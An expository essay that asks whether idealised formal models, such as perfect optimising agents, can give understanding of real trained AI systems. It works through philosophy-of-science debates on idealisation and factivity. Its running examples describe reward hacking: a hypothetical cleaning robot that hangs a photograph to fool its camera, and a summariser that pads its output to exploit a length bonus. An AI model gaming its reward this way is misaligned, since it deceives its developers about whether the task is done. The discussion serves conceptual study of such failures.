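# Whether idealised formal models can give understanding of real AI systems without being accurate

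## Formal models, their targets and the problem of false assumptions

A formal model is a simplified, usually mathematical, structure that researchers study to learn about something else. Physicists use formal models to study gases and planets, economists use them to study markets, and AI safety researchers use them to reason about how AI systems behave during and after training. Nearly all of these models make assumptions that their users know are false. Philosophers of science have long asked how people can learn from such models, and AI has given the question practical importance.

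Suppose a researcher works out on paper how a cleaning robot would behave. She models it as an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions, and gives it a fixed list of possible actions. A camera scores each action by how clean the room looks afterwards, and the agent always takes the action with the highest score. Mopping the floor scores 10. Hanging a photograph of a clean room in front of the camera scores 11 but leaves the floor dirty. The agent therefore hangs the photograph, and would do so even if that scored only 10.001 or were the nine-billionth action on the list. It takes one line to prove the general result that an agent that maximises the score perfectly will fool the camera if some action that fools it scores higher than every action that doesn't.

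She knows that no trained network, the kind of program inside today's AI systems, checks every option and takes the best. A real robot might never discover the photograph. She still says she has learnt that a score that differs from what the designers wanted is a hazard in real robots, and that the hazard grows as the robot gets better at scoring. The proof covers only the perfect case, so it doesn't show that the hazard grows. Yet it does seem to have taught her something about real robots, though it is surprisingly hard to say what.

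Published models often rest on idealised assumptions. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) treats an AI as a single agent learning in a stationary environment, one whose rules never change. The agent settles on whichever of its available pictures of the world best fits the data its own behaviour produces, then chooses a best response to what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives the agent's beliefs from a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that specify which variables influence which. One of its worked examples features a medical AI that learns the precise effect of every treatment, which no real system does.

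Researchers gain different things from such assumptions. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) explains that some of its models assume rational humans, partly because its philosophical sources do and partly because the mathematics is easier. Bad outcomes still occur in these models, which shows that rationality alone does not protect people. The paper acknowledges that the assumption also makes it harder to judge whether a proposed remedy would matter in the real world. This defence works because assuming rationality should make bad outcomes less likely. The researcher modelling the cleaning robot cannot use the same defence, since the agent's perfection causes the harm in her model and a clumsier robot might be harmless.

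### Models, targets and accuracy

The target of a model is the thing, or kind of thing, that people use it to learn about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* splits this learning into two stages. A researcher first builds the model and works out what follows from it, then translates the findings into claims about the target. In the cleaning case, the proof completes the first stage with certainty but contributes nothing to the second, so all the doubt is about the translation.

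A model is accurate in a given respect when the target matches it in that respect, to within the margin the user needs. No model is accurate in every respect. A small wooden car in a wind tunnel has the real car's shape but not its materials. Even when a model is accurate, it can be difficult to draw conclusions about the target from it. Engineers who tow a 1:100 scale model of a ship cannot calculate the real ship's water resistance by multiplying the model's by 100, because the relation between the two is complicated and nonlinear.

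The word "model" is ambiguous. In *Models and Theories* (2023), Frigg sets aside several irrelevant senses, including the model student, the model railway and the latest model of a laptop. Machine learning adds a more confusing one, since engineers call the trained network itself a model, as in "language model". From here on, "model" means the formal structure on paper, and the trained AI is called a "network" or a "system".

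The term "toy model" needs the same care. In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, the researcher who blogs as kindxiaoming applies it to any study with simple data, a simple network or both, which includes a small network trained in a laboratory. In this report, that is just a small network. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* discusses simple stand-ins that help non-experts follow an opaque program, and describes the target of such a stand-in as "another model". In this report's terms, that target is a network.

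### Leaving out and distorting

An idealisation is an assumption in a model that its users know to be false of the target. The standard illustration is the pendulum, which Frigg works through as a swing in a schoolyard. A teacher wants to know where a child on the swing will be at each moment. She assumes that the ropes are rigid rods, that ropes and seat weigh nothing, and that the child's whole mass sits at a single point. She also assumes that gravity is the only force at work, so there is no air resistance and no friction at the axle. Newton's law of motion then gives

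d²θ/dt² = −(g/l) sin θ

where θ is the angle between the rope and the vertical, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and l is the distance from the axle to the point mass. The child's mass has cancelled out. For angles up to about π/8 radians, or 22.5 degrees, sin θ is close to θ itself, and putting θ in its place yields a steady oscillation:

θ(t) = A cos ωt + B sin ωt, with ω = √(g/l)

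The numbers A and B depend on how the child starts. If l is 2 metres, one full swing there and back takes about 2.8 seconds.

Philosophers sort the teacher's false assumptions into two kinds. An Aristotelian idealisation leaves something out, and a Galilean one distorts something that stays in. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, classify the assumption that an active cause is absent as Aristotelian, so ignoring air resistance is of this kind. The point mass is Galilean, because the child does have a mass but the teacher has misdescribed where it is. Replacing sin θ with θ is what Frigg calls an approximation, and it belongs to neither kind. An approximation replaces one mathematical expression with a nearby one, which makes sense even without a swing.

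Frigg would count the omission of air resistance as a distortion. The teacher's equations describe forces, so leaving one out gets the forces wrong, whereas leaving out the colour of the seat implies nothing false because the equations do not describe colours. This seems right as far as it goes, and it means that whether an omission introduces a falsehood depends on what else is in the model. But everyone agrees that "no air resistance" is false of the real swing, which is enough to raise the problem, and the older labels are still useful for saying where the falsehood came from. The cleaning case has both an omission and a distortion. The researcher leaves out the time and computing power that a search would take, and she turns the robot's habit of doing what has scored well into a law that it always does what scores best.

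How much harm a false assumption does depends on the question. The teacher's formula works for the first few swings, but after ten minutes without a push the real swing has stopped, while the formula still predicts full swings. She can correct this by adding a term for air resistance, because she knows she left it out. Frigg calls an idealisation controlled when its users know which factors are missing, can estimate the error and could in principle put the factors back. Some models cannot be corrected this way. Physicists who treat an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid did not build the model by removing features from a real nucleus one at a time, so they cannot reach an accurate description by restoring them.

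The assumption of perfect optimisation looks more like the liquid drop than the swing, because nobody has listed the ways in which a trained network falls short of the perfect agent and given each one a term in an equation.

On Frigg's view, whether an assumption is an idealisation depends on how the target is, whatever anyone believes about it. Until the late 1990s, for example, climate models left out vegetation, which affects the carbon in the atmosphere and so the temperature. Frigg counts that omission as an idealisation because of how the earth works. The narrower definition keeps the word "know" in "know to be false" because known and unnoticed false assumptions call for different responses. A researcher who knows that an assumption is false can change it and see what happens to her result, but she cannot do this with an assumption she has not noticed.

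### Prediction, explanation and understanding

A toy model is both very simple and strongly idealised. Reutlinger and colleagues add that it must refer to some phenomenon, which distinguishes it from a model that only organises data, and they admit that the boundary is vague. Simplicity and idealisation vary independently, so a model with thousands of parts can rest on assumptions that are far from true, and a model with two parts can be nearly true.

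The Lotka–Volterra model, a well-known toy model in ecology, describes how populations of predators and prey affect each other. According to Frigg, it treats every fish in the Adriatic as either predator or prey and assumes that the two groups interact by one simple law. The model does not accurately describe any actual population, but it roughly reproduces how growth speeds up and slows down when resources are limited.

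Whether such a model is useful depends on what one wants from it. To predict is to say what the target will do, when and how much. To explain is to say why something happens. To understand a subject is, roughly, to grasp it well enough to reason about unfamiliar cases. A model can serve one of these aims without serving the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that cheap computing power tempts scientists to build ever more complex simulations, which may fit the data better without improving anyone's understanding of the mechanisms. Toy models usually predict poorly, and scientists keep them for other reasons. The ecologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that no single model can be as accurate, as general and as simple as possible at once, so a modeller who gives up accuracy may gain generality or simplicity in return.

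As Reutlinger and colleagues put it, the sceptic's reply is that toy models may be only "mathematized science fiction", and that we can learn no more about the world from them than from a fairy tale.

The cleaning model fails as a prediction because, taken literally, it implies that every robot with a flawed score will find the flaw at once. It has better prospects as an explanation. If a real robot does hang up the photograph, the model suggests that it did so because the photograph scored higher than mopping, and researchers can test that. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* argues that when a model posits a mechanism that could turn out to be false, researchers can hope to design an experiment that looks for it. Here they might raise and lower the score for the photograph and watch whether robots use the trick more or less often. Either result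 would be evidence about real robots, which the proof does not provide. It is disputed whether the model could explain anything while its assumptions stay false, since many philosophers hold that whatever does the explaining must be true.

### How training works, in outline

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters. Text, images or sensor readings go in, and an output comes out that depends on the parameters. Training is the process that sets them. Developers choose a loss, a single number L(w) that is high when a network with parameters w does badly on the training data and low when it does well. They then lower it by gradient descent. At each step a computer works out the gradient ∇L(w), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and shifts the parameters a little the other way:

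w(new) = w(old) − η ∇L(w(old))

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random sample of the data, and training repeats the step a great many times.

Developers often train systems that act with a reward, a number that scores an action or its result. A policy is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each situation s. Reward training changes the network's parameters to increase the average reward its policy produces.

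A theorist can define the perfect agent as the one whose policy has the highest expected reward of all possible policies, but training does not guarantee that a network will end up with that policy. Training starts from a particular setting of the parameters, changes them in small steps, and stops when the developers run out of time or money or are satisfied with the result. If a robot learns only from its own attempts and never tries the photograph, training will never reinforce that action, however well it would have scored.

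Deployment is the use of the system in the world after training. The parameters usually stay fixed during deployment, but the system may be used in situations quite unlike those in the training data.

### Claims about systems that nobody can test

The teacher can always test the model in the schoolyard with a stopwatch. Some of the most important claims about AI cannot be checked this way, because they concern systems that nobody has built yet or failures too dangerous to provoke on purpose. The theorems on whether capable agents tend to seek power are an example. Experiments on present systems help, but applying their results to later, more capable systems requires a separate argument, which may come mainly from a formal model.

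People who decide whether to release a system face the problem directly. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that these decision-makers should show that they understand the decision well enough, in a form that others can examine. This includes finding the idealisations in the safety argument and showing that each is "true enough" for the decision. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code, and on the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found idealisations at every level of uncertainty, but the kind of support available varied. Where uncertainty is low, direct measurements on the system can support an argument. Where it is extreme, the support may have to come mainly from structural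 and theoretical arguments. The trials show that the method can be applied, but the team has not yet tried out the tests it devised for whether a decision-maker has understood the material.

Other sciences also have targets that researchers cannot manipulate. Physicists cannot manipulate black holes, for example, but they can manipulate a kind of very cold gas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some philosophers argue that, under certain conditions, experiments on the gas can confirm that black holes emit radiation, while others are unconvinced. The gas is at least a physical thing that can behave in ways the experimenter did not expect, whereas a perfect agent on paper does only what its definition entails.

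The forum post *the pea the mouse and the llm* defends simplicity on historical grounds. Scientists still have only a partial and local understanding of how large networks work inside, and basic science has almost always started with something simple enough to handle and rich enough to matter, as Mendel did with peas, rather than with the biggest and most complicated object. This is a good argument for studying small networks but a weaker one for studying perfect agents, because Mendel's peas were real plants that inherited their traits as other plants do, while a perfect agent is not a small or simple example of a trained network.

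## What it is to understand a subject

People who defend models of perfect agents usually claim that the models give understanding. "Understanding" can mean several things, which are easiest to tell apart with an example.

Suppose developers train a system to summarise long documents. They cannot read every summary, so they train a scoring program on a few thousand human ratings and use its scores as the reward. Over a month the average score rises from 6 to 9. Each week a panel of readers checks a small sample, and from the third week on they like the summaries less and less.

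An engineer who has seen both charts knows that the score rose while quality fell, but she may have no idea why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) similarly notes that people can know that it is raining just by opening their eyes, while knowing very little about why it is raining or when it will stop. Philosophers call this kind of knowledge "knowing that", or propositional knowledge.

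A colleague looks for the cause and finds that the longer summaries in the original ratings were mostly the better ones, so the scoring program gives extra points for length, and training has produced summaries full of padding. He now understands why quality fell. This is explanatory understanding, which concerns why (or sometimes how) a particular thing came about.

Neither of them needs to understand reward training. Someone who did could say what a different scoring program would probably have done, why a penalty for length might only lead to some other trick, and which warning signs to look for next time. Understanding a whole subject is called objectual understanding. *Explicating Objectual Understanding* (Baumberger 2019) gives the examples of understanding the tides through Newton's theory of gravitation and the First World War through a work of history. Objectual understanding normally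 includes a good deal of explanatory understanding. It also seems to be what the researcher with the cleaning robot was claiming, since she wasn't trying to explain the behaviour of any particular robot.

### Relations within a body of information

The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig introduced the term "objectual understanding". On his account, a person understands a subject when she grasps how the central pieces of information about it are related. A student who has memorised a textbook may know all the pieces without grasping how they are related. The relations can be explanatory, logical or probabilistic, and the summary example contains all three kinds. The bonus for length explains the padding. The two charts logically imply that the score does not simply measure what the panel thinks. A 600-word summary is more likely than a short one to annoy its readers. Kvanvig also requires the central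 information to be true, though he allows mistakes about minor matters.

Catherine Elgin describes understanding as "an epistemic commitment to a comprehensive, systematically linked body of information" (quoted in Gordon 2019, *Elgin on understanding*). On her account, a person must endorse the information as well as see how it fits together, and must also know how to use it. Elgin does not require the information to be mostly true, partly because scientists understand so much through idealised models.

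Elgin wants to exclude people who get things right for the wrong reason. Her example is Meg, a driver from a small town in Kansas who visits New York City. Drivers there may not turn right at a red light, though they may in most of the United States. Meg waits at every red light, but only because the traffic frightens her, so she complies with the law without knowing how to obey it. Similarly, an engineer who kept every summary short so that it would fit on a phone screen would avoid the padding without understanding anything about it.

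Elgin concludes that know-how means acting on account of a rule. Gordon objects that experts sometimes succeed in ways that no rule yet covers. When Ulrich Salchow performed a new rotating jump in 1909, skating had no standard for it, but he was plainly exercising know-how. Gordon suggests treating know-how as a competence, a disposition to succeed reliably in the conditions people care about. This account suits AI research better, because a researcher who understands reward training should be able to cope with a failure that nobody has described.

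### Whether explanations are enough

Would the colleague understand reward training if he had enough explanations of the kind he found, or would something still be missing? Kvanvig holds that objectual understanding does not reduce to explanatory understanding. He asks us to imagine an electron that has an equal chance of going left or right, and goes left. Nothing caused it to go left rather than right, so nobody can understand why it did, but a physicist can understand the system the electron belongs to.

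Khalifa (2011), in *Is understanding explanatory or objectual?*, replies that the example fits the opposite view just as well. Perhaps the physicist does not understand the electron's going left at all, and understands the system because she can explain how it works. Khalifa also doubts that the electron's path is beyond explanation. Scientists often explain chance events by deriving their probabilities from a theory. A nucleus of uranium-238, if no outside radiation disturbs it, emits an alpha particle within a time θ with probability

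1 − exp(−λθ)

where λ is a constant for that kind of nucleus. When one such nucleus decays, the law helps to explain the decay without having guaranteed it, because a different kind of nucleus would have had a different probability. Even odds make no difference. A diner who hears that sea bass is on special has a fifty-fifty chance of ordering it, and otherwise has his usual eggplant. Had he not heard, he would almost certainly have ordered the eggplant, so hearing about the special helps to explain why he had the sea bass instead.

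Khalifa then proposes a reduction of his own. He insists on fair comparisons. Understanding reward training is more than understanding why one training run went wrong, but only because the topic is bigger, so it should be compared with understanding how and why reward training does what it does. He also assumes that logical and probabilistic relations add to understanding only when they play some part in explaining, for instance by helping someone to give a correct explanation or to see why it is better than its rivals. The link between length and annoyed readers adds to understanding because it supports the colleague's explanation.

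Classification is a hard case for this view. Eighteenth-century biologists sorted animals by their anatomy and could then correctly predict features they could not explain. Baumberger reports that Victor Gijsbers counts this as understanding. Khalifa's intuition is that people who reason well but lack explanations can classify and describe a body of information without understanding it. He admits that he has no decisive argument for this, but he has argued elsewhere that a correct explanation would always give greater understanding. Baumberger answers that even if so, there may still be a lower degree of understanding without an explanation. This seems right. An engineer who has sorted fifty failed training runs into types, and can tell from a new run's type what else will be wrong with it, is much better off than one with an unsorted list. It would be odd to say that she understands nothing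 more about the subject until she learns the causes.

Mathematics is hard for a different reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* points out that people can understand the quadratic formula although nothing caused it to be true. Khalifa can allow for this because he accepts many kinds of explanation, including mathematical ones. But explanation usually runs in one direction, while mathematical facts can often be derived from each other. For example, a student can use the quadratic formula to show that the two solutions of ax² + bx + c = 0 have sum −b/a and product c/a, or she can start from those facts and derive the formula. Seeing the connection surely improves her understanding of such equations, though it is unclear which fact explains the other. Khalifa could say that each derivation is an explanation in its own setting. But as he accepts more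 kinds of explanation, his reduction becomes easier to defend and rules out less.

Baumberger, in *Types of understanding*, sides with Kvanvig and argues that neither kind of understanding reduces to the other. The disagreement has only a limited effect on models of AI because, as Khalifa reconstructs Kvanvig's account, purely logical and probabilistic relations can suffice for understanding only where no explanation exists. The behaviour of trained systems has an explanation, even when nobody has found it. So on either view, a theorem about perfect agents cannot by itself give a researcher understanding of real robots. She must also grasp some explanation of what the robots do, and the theorem is useful if it helps her find one or see why it holds.

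### What grasping might be

All these accounts rely on the word "grasp", which philosophers often leave as a metaphor, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Michael Strevens's "simple view" is that someone understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a correct scientific explanation of it. Kelp calls people who tie understanding to correct explanations "explanationists". Their view is attractive because it excludes the conspiracy theorist who feels that he understands everything.

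According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strevens holds in *Depth* (2008) that a person first grasps a relation between statements, typically that a conclusion follows from certain premises. If the argument is of the right kind, this relation mirrors a causal relation in the world, and by grasping it she also grasps the causal relation. Someone who follows the derivation for the swing sees that the length of the rope and the strength of gravity determine the time of each swing, and so sees how they produce it. In the cleaning case the conclusion also follows from the premises, but it is harder to say what the proof mirrors, because no real robot compares every possible action.

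Other philosophers think that grasping is an ability. Teachers treat it as one when they set exam questions that students have not seen before. Alison Hills lists six abilities that people need to understand why something is so. They must be able to follow someone else's explanation, give it in their own words, reason from cause to effect and from effect to cause, and do both again in a similar case. The colleague in the summary example has found that a bonus for length leads to padding. If he grasps this, he should be able to work out that a bonus for compliments would lead to flattery, and to suspect such a bonus when he sees a system that flatters.

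Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks apply a related test to theories. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms, without an exact calculation. A teacher who finds the swing theory intelligible can see at once that a longer rope makes a slower swing and that a heavier child makes no difference. A pupil could get both answers by putting numbers into the formula and still have no idea why they came out that way. Baumberger cites work by Mark Newman, according to which most novices who can solve quantitative problems almost as well as their expert teachers still fail at the qualitative ones.

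Kelp objects to accounts of this sort by imagining a being that knows everything but sits idle, making no predictions and drawing no inferences. He thinks this being would surely understand everything, although it manipulates nothing. But someone can have an ability without using it. Gordon, discussing know-how, gives the example of a skater who knows how to do a triple lutz even while lying in bed. If the idle being could draw the inferences when asked, it has the ability, and if it could not, it is much less obvious that it understands.

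Toy models pass the test of intelligibility most easily, but that test was designed for theories. A person can see all the consequences of a theory even if the theory is badly wrong about the world.

### Understanding by degrees

Baumberger deals with this by treating understanding as a matter of degree instead of looking for a single line between people who understand and people who do not. He holds that a person understands a subject by means of a theory, which can be a model, only if she is sufficiently committed to it. Her understanding is then better or worse along three dimensions: how well she grasps the theory, how well it fits the facts (which he calls answering to the facts) and how strong her reasons are for relying on it. The context determines how good her understanding must be for people to say, without qualification, that she understands.

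Baumberger argues for each dimension of understanding by comparing cases that differ only in that dimension. If two climate scientists use the same model with equal justification and can both run it on a computer, but only one can also tell from experience how the results would change with different components, that scientist understands climate change better. Baumberger uses astronomy to argue that understanding also depends on answering to the facts. In the sixteenth century, Ptolemy's earth-centred theory was easier for its adherents to use than Copernicus's was for his, and it predicted better. De Regt and Gijsbers accept that the Ptolemaic astronomer therefore had the better understanding. Baumberger imagines a moment when both theories were equally usable and successful, and says that the Copernican would then have understood the planets better, because the planets do go round the sun.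 His case for justification is that a scientist who can judge for herself how well the model fits the data understands more than one who has to take her colleagues' word for it.

Commitment is different, because believing a theory more fervently does not improve anyone's understanding. By commitment, Baumberger means acceptance for a purpose, which need not involve belief, since nobody believes a model that she knows to be idealised. A scientist might accept a climate model for projecting the average global temperature in 2100 but not for projecting rainfall around the Mediterranean.

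Philosophers dispute whether understanding requires even this much. Gordon describes Stella, a professor who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches advanced seminars on it and impresses everyone with her command of the theory. She seems to understand evolution without endorsing it, and Gordon doubts that distinguishing belief from acceptance solves the problem. Baumberger discusses a scientist who correctly works out why the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, then loses confidence in his account because of a deliberate cover-up. Baumberger concludes that the account makes the explosion understandable to others but that the scientist himself does not understand it. One difference is that Stella still uses the theory in her teaching, whereas the scientist does not use his account.

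### A toy model on this scale

A toy model of the summary system shows how far apart the dimensions can come. Let n be the number of words in a summary. The model assumes that all summaries have the same length and that training can change nothing else about them. It sets

score = n/200 and quality = n(400 − n)/40,000

Quality peaks at 1 when summaries are 200 words long and falls to 0 at 400 words. Training starts with 100-word summaries and raises the score by gradient steps, each of which makes the summaries a little longer. The score keeps rising, while quality climbs from 0.75 to 1 and then declines.

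Anyone who has followed this can see what the model implies without doing any sums. Doubling the bonus for length makes the decline start sooner, but still at 200 words. A cap of 200 words prevents it. A system that starts at 250 words gets worse from the first step. These are the qualitative consequences that de Regt and Dieks ask for, so the model does very well on grasp.

The model answers poorly to the facts. Baumberger measures this by how similar a model is to its target in the respects that matter, which often depends on how many of the features that make a difference it represents, and how well. A real network can change the tone, order, vocabulary and honesty of its summaries, and the scoring program may react to all of these. Nobody has measured a quality curve, and the one above was chosen because its shape is easy to work with. The model is right about one important thing, which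 is that training kept reinforcing something that earned points after it had stopped helping readers.

An exact copy of the real network, by contrast, resembles it in every respect, but hardly anyone can draw a conclusion from the copy without running it. Baumberger describes a milder form of this trade-off in climate science, where models may become too complex for people to understand as they represent more processes.

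Justification can change while the other two stay the same. If the developers shortened the summaries and the readers' opinion recovered, the engineer would have a better reason to rely on the toy model, though the model would resemble the network no more closely than before.

Baumberger offers no formula for combining the dimensions, and he concedes to a reviewer that many comparisons therefore have no automatic answer. But he says that their weighting depends partly on the purpose. For teaching, a good grasp of a model often matters more than the model's close similarity to its target, while reliable projections of regional climate require that similarity. By the same reasoning, the length model might suit a new engineer but be inadequate for deciding whether to release the system.

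An assessment of understanding can also mistake mastery of a model for understanding of its subject. John Greco distinguishes what a person understands from the representation through which she understands it, as a visitor might understand the layout of Manhattan through a map. The length model is such a representation, and mastering it is not enough for understanding reward training. Carter and Gordon (2016), in *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief*, describe a student who masters Ptolemy's astronomy and gets a perfect score in the exam. They argue that she understands the theory only if she realises that it is false. Baumberger similarly requires users of idealised models to have some idea of how a model departs from reality and when the difference is negligible. An engineer who knew every consequence of the length model but took it for a description of the network would not meet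 that requirement.

How much a false assumption damages understanding depends partly on how broad the subject is. If a house burned down because of faulty wiring, a person who blames an arsonist does not understand why it burned down, however much else she knows about fires. Similarly, if the summaries got worse because of a batch of corrupted documents, and length had nothing to do with it, the colleague whose one explanation is length does not understand why quality fell. Someone who understands reward training has many connected beliefs, and can be wrong about length while still being right that scores stand in for what developers want, that training exploits the gap between them, and that a fresh sample of human opinion can reveal it. A broader subject therefore leaves more room for false beliefs, as long as her other beliefs don't depend heavily on them. If she thought that training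 directly rewarded the system for pleasing the weekly panel, most of what she concluded from that would also be wrong.

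## Whether understanding requires truth

An engineer who thinks that training rewards her system for pleasing the weekly panel is wrong, and she would understand reward training better if she corrected her mistake. The length model's assumption that all summaries have the same length is a different sort of falsehood. Its users don't believe the assumption, and learning that it is false doesn't make them stop using the model.

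Knowledge requires truth. If a summary has 300 words, nobody can know that it has 200. Philosophers call knowledge "factive" for this reason, and they disagree about whether understanding is factive too. The main argument that it isn't starts from idealised models:

1. Science gives us understanding of its subjects.
2. Idealised models are part of that understanding, and not only a route to it.
3. Those models are false.
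4. So understanding does not require truth.

Hardly anyone in this debate rejects (1), since that would mean physicists do not understand gases and biologists do not understand evolution. Critics dispute (2), (3) or the step to (4).

Philosophers differ over how much truth understanding requires. Strict factivists hold that everything that makes up a person's understanding must be true. Quasi-factivists allow falsehoods that are peripheral or close to the truth. Non-factivists hold that a plain falsehood can be central to understanding.

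Doyle, Egan and colleagues (2019), in *Non‑factive Understanding*, define non-factivism more precisely. On their definition, non-factivism is correct if some false claim p provides understanding of some subject x, and people who dropped p, or replaced it with something more accurate, would not understand x any better. The last condition excludes cases that a quasi-factivist can accept. For example, Copernicus gained some understanding of the planets from the false claim that their orbits are circles, but Kepler's more accurate ellipses gave more, so this case does not support non-factivism.

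### One mole of carbon dioxide

Both sides usually argue about the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T the temperature in kelvins and R a constant. The law does not refer to molecules. As Doyle and colleagues point out, the false assumption enters when physicists explain the law, so they are trying to understand the law, and the assumption is part of how they understand it.

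The explanation starts from a sum over all the states that the gas could be in:

Z = Σ e^(−E/kT)

where E is the energy of a state and k is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose that the N molecules never interact. The sum then splits into N identical factors, one for each molecule, and each factor is proportional to V, because a molecule in twice the space has twice as many places to be. So

Z = V^N f(T)^N / N!

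where f(T) depends only on temperature. The pressure is kT times the rate at which ln Z grows with V, which comes to NkT/V. Since Nk equals nR, this is the ideal gas law.

Real molecules attract each other at a distance and collide when they meet, so the assumption that they do not interact is false. Doyle and colleagues add that it also conflicts with the rest of the derivation, because a gas whose molecules never interacted could not settle into the equilibrium that gives it a definite temperature and pressure. But without the assumption, the derivation cannot get past the first equation, since each molecule's position affects the energy of all the others and the sum can no longer be split up by molecule.

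Van der Waals's equation allows for both effects:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant a represents the attraction between molecules and b the space they take up. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.59 L² atm/mol² and b about 0.0427 L/mol. For one mole in a one-litre container at 300 K, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres and van der Waals's equation gives 22.1, so the ideal figure is about 11 per cent higher. In a 24.6-litre container, both figures are close to one atmosphere and differ by about 0.4 per cent.

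In the large container, the false assumption introduces almost no error and makes the derivation possible. It also highlights that the pressure of a thin gas hardly depends on which gas it is. A mole of nitrogen at the same temperature would exert almost exactly the same pressure.

If the gauge on the small container reads about 22 atmospheres, a chemist who has only the ideal law cannot explain why, because the assumption leaves out the cause. The law is still nearly right about some things. It implies that warming the gas by 30 degrees adds 2.5 atmospheres, and van der Waals's equation gives 2.6.

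### Felicitous falsehoods

The best-known defence of premise (2) is Elgin's *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022). A felicitous falsehood is a representation whose inaccuracy helps people see something about the target that a more accurate one would obscure. Elgin thinks scientists ought to ignore certain details, not just that they may.

Elgin explains how an inaccurate model can give understanding by comparing models to samples. A paint card refers to its own colour, but not to its size or paper. She calls this exemplification. The ideal gas law exemplifies the way pressure, volume and temperature vary together. A physicist works out what follows within the model, then attributes that relation to the real gas, treating it as an ideal gas with some distortions.

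One of Elgin's cases is water dripping from a tap. Just before a drop breaks off, physicists treat the water as a vertical line and neglect gravity. The simplified equations show why different liquids, dripping in very different circumstances, have the same shape at the breaking point. Nobody can solve the full equations, but Elgin argues that the simple model would still be needed if someone did. The solution would give different details for every liquid and every tap, and the shared shape would be hard to find among them. This is why she objects to calling models crutches for weak minds. She compares them to calculus, which lets physicists work out things they otherwise couldn't, and which nobody expects a finished science to discard.

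The same reasoning is meant to explain why physicists keep the ideal gas law although they have something much more accurate, the virial equation:

PV/nRT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

B accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for interactions among three, and so on, and physicists can make the equation as precise as they like by adding terms. Elgin appeals to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should not give more information than the purpose of the conversation requires. Someone who mentions the extra terms suggests that they matter. Elgin thinks the rule also holds for understanding, because people grasp how the relevant factors are related more easily when the irrelevant ones are left out.

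This makes a good case that accuracy can hide a pattern, but the pattern itself seems to be true. Different liquids do break off in the same shape, and her critics will say that this truth is what the physicist understands.

In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Angela Potochnik defends premise (2) in a way that takes this into account. She separates an idealisation, such as the assumption that molecules do not interact, from the idealised representation it makes possible, such as the ideal gas law. She holds that people understand a phenomenon when they grasp a causal pattern that it fits and that bears on what they want to know. A can of hairspray left in a hot car fits the pattern in the ideal gas law. It also fits the pattern of the greenhouse effect, since light passes through the windows more easily than the heat the seats give off. Which pattern gives understanding depends on whether someone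 is asking about the can or the car.

Potochnik thinks that science gives us knowledge of truths about patterns and, through it, understanding of phenomena. Someone can understand that the pressure in a balloon doubled because its volume halved and PV = nRT, but they can't know that PV = nRT in this balloon, because it isn't strictly true there.

Potochnik argues in *Abandoning Veritism* that a false assumption can be part of the understanding a model gives, even when the pattern the model shows is true. Her example is game theory, which biologists and political scientists both use to explain how cooperation can benefit everyone involved, whether bacteria or governments. The models assume that strategies spread in proportion to their success. Bacteria actually inherit their traits through genes, but a model that included genes would no longer apply to governments, so it would not show the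 pattern the two share. She argues that the assumption is also informative, because a biologist who uses it for bacteria indicates that their real system of inheritance does not stop them from fitting the pattern.

Potochnik also allows idealisations about factors that do affect the outcome. Biologists who study natural selection often assume an infinite population, which removes genetic drift, the effect of chance on which traits survive. She accepts this even where drift did affect the result, as long as it did not overwhelm selection. She also accepts using the ideal gas law for a gas whose pressure departs from it somewhat, but not too much. On her view, the law might help someone understand the gas in the one-litre container, provided they wanted to know why warming it raised the pressure rather than why the gauge read 22.

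### Whether the false part does any work

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that the false part of an idealisation provides only convenience. They first show that the idealisation makes a calculation easier or some feature easier to notice. They then look for a more accurate derivation that reaches the same conclusions with more effort. Finally, they argue that the idealisation yields truths only where it approximates that derivation.

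The virial equation provides that derivation for gases. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K, van der Waals's constants make the second virial coefficient, B, about −0.103 litres. B/V is therefore about −0.004 in the 24.6-litre container and about −0.10 in the one-litre container. A physicist who works through this learns that interactions hardly matter in the large container, so the ideal law is nearly accurate there, but that they do matter in the small one. She could not have learnt this from the assumption that molecules never interact, because the assumption is the same in both cases. This is strong evidence that the reliable information comes from somewhere other than that assumption.

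Sullivan and Khalifa ask whether falsehoods have any epistemic value (value for knowing and understanding) because of the understanding they provide. They set aside whether understanding is factive, and they claim only to have shifted the burden of proof. But their argument still bears on premise (2), because something that merely saves effort, as a calculator does, need not be part of what a person understands.

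An obvious objection is that without the easy model, scientists might never have noticed that the interactions are irrelevant. Sullivan and Khalifa reply that helping someone in this way is not enough to give a model epistemic value. They imagine people who can see that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by supposing that gas particles form a community that has banished Einstein. The supposition helps them reach a truth, but it would be odd to credit it with epistemic value.

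They also try to explain why idealised models seem to give more understanding. A simple model is easy to understand, which they call legibility, and people confuse understanding the model with understanding the phenomenon. An engineer who had just mastered the length model might make this mistake.

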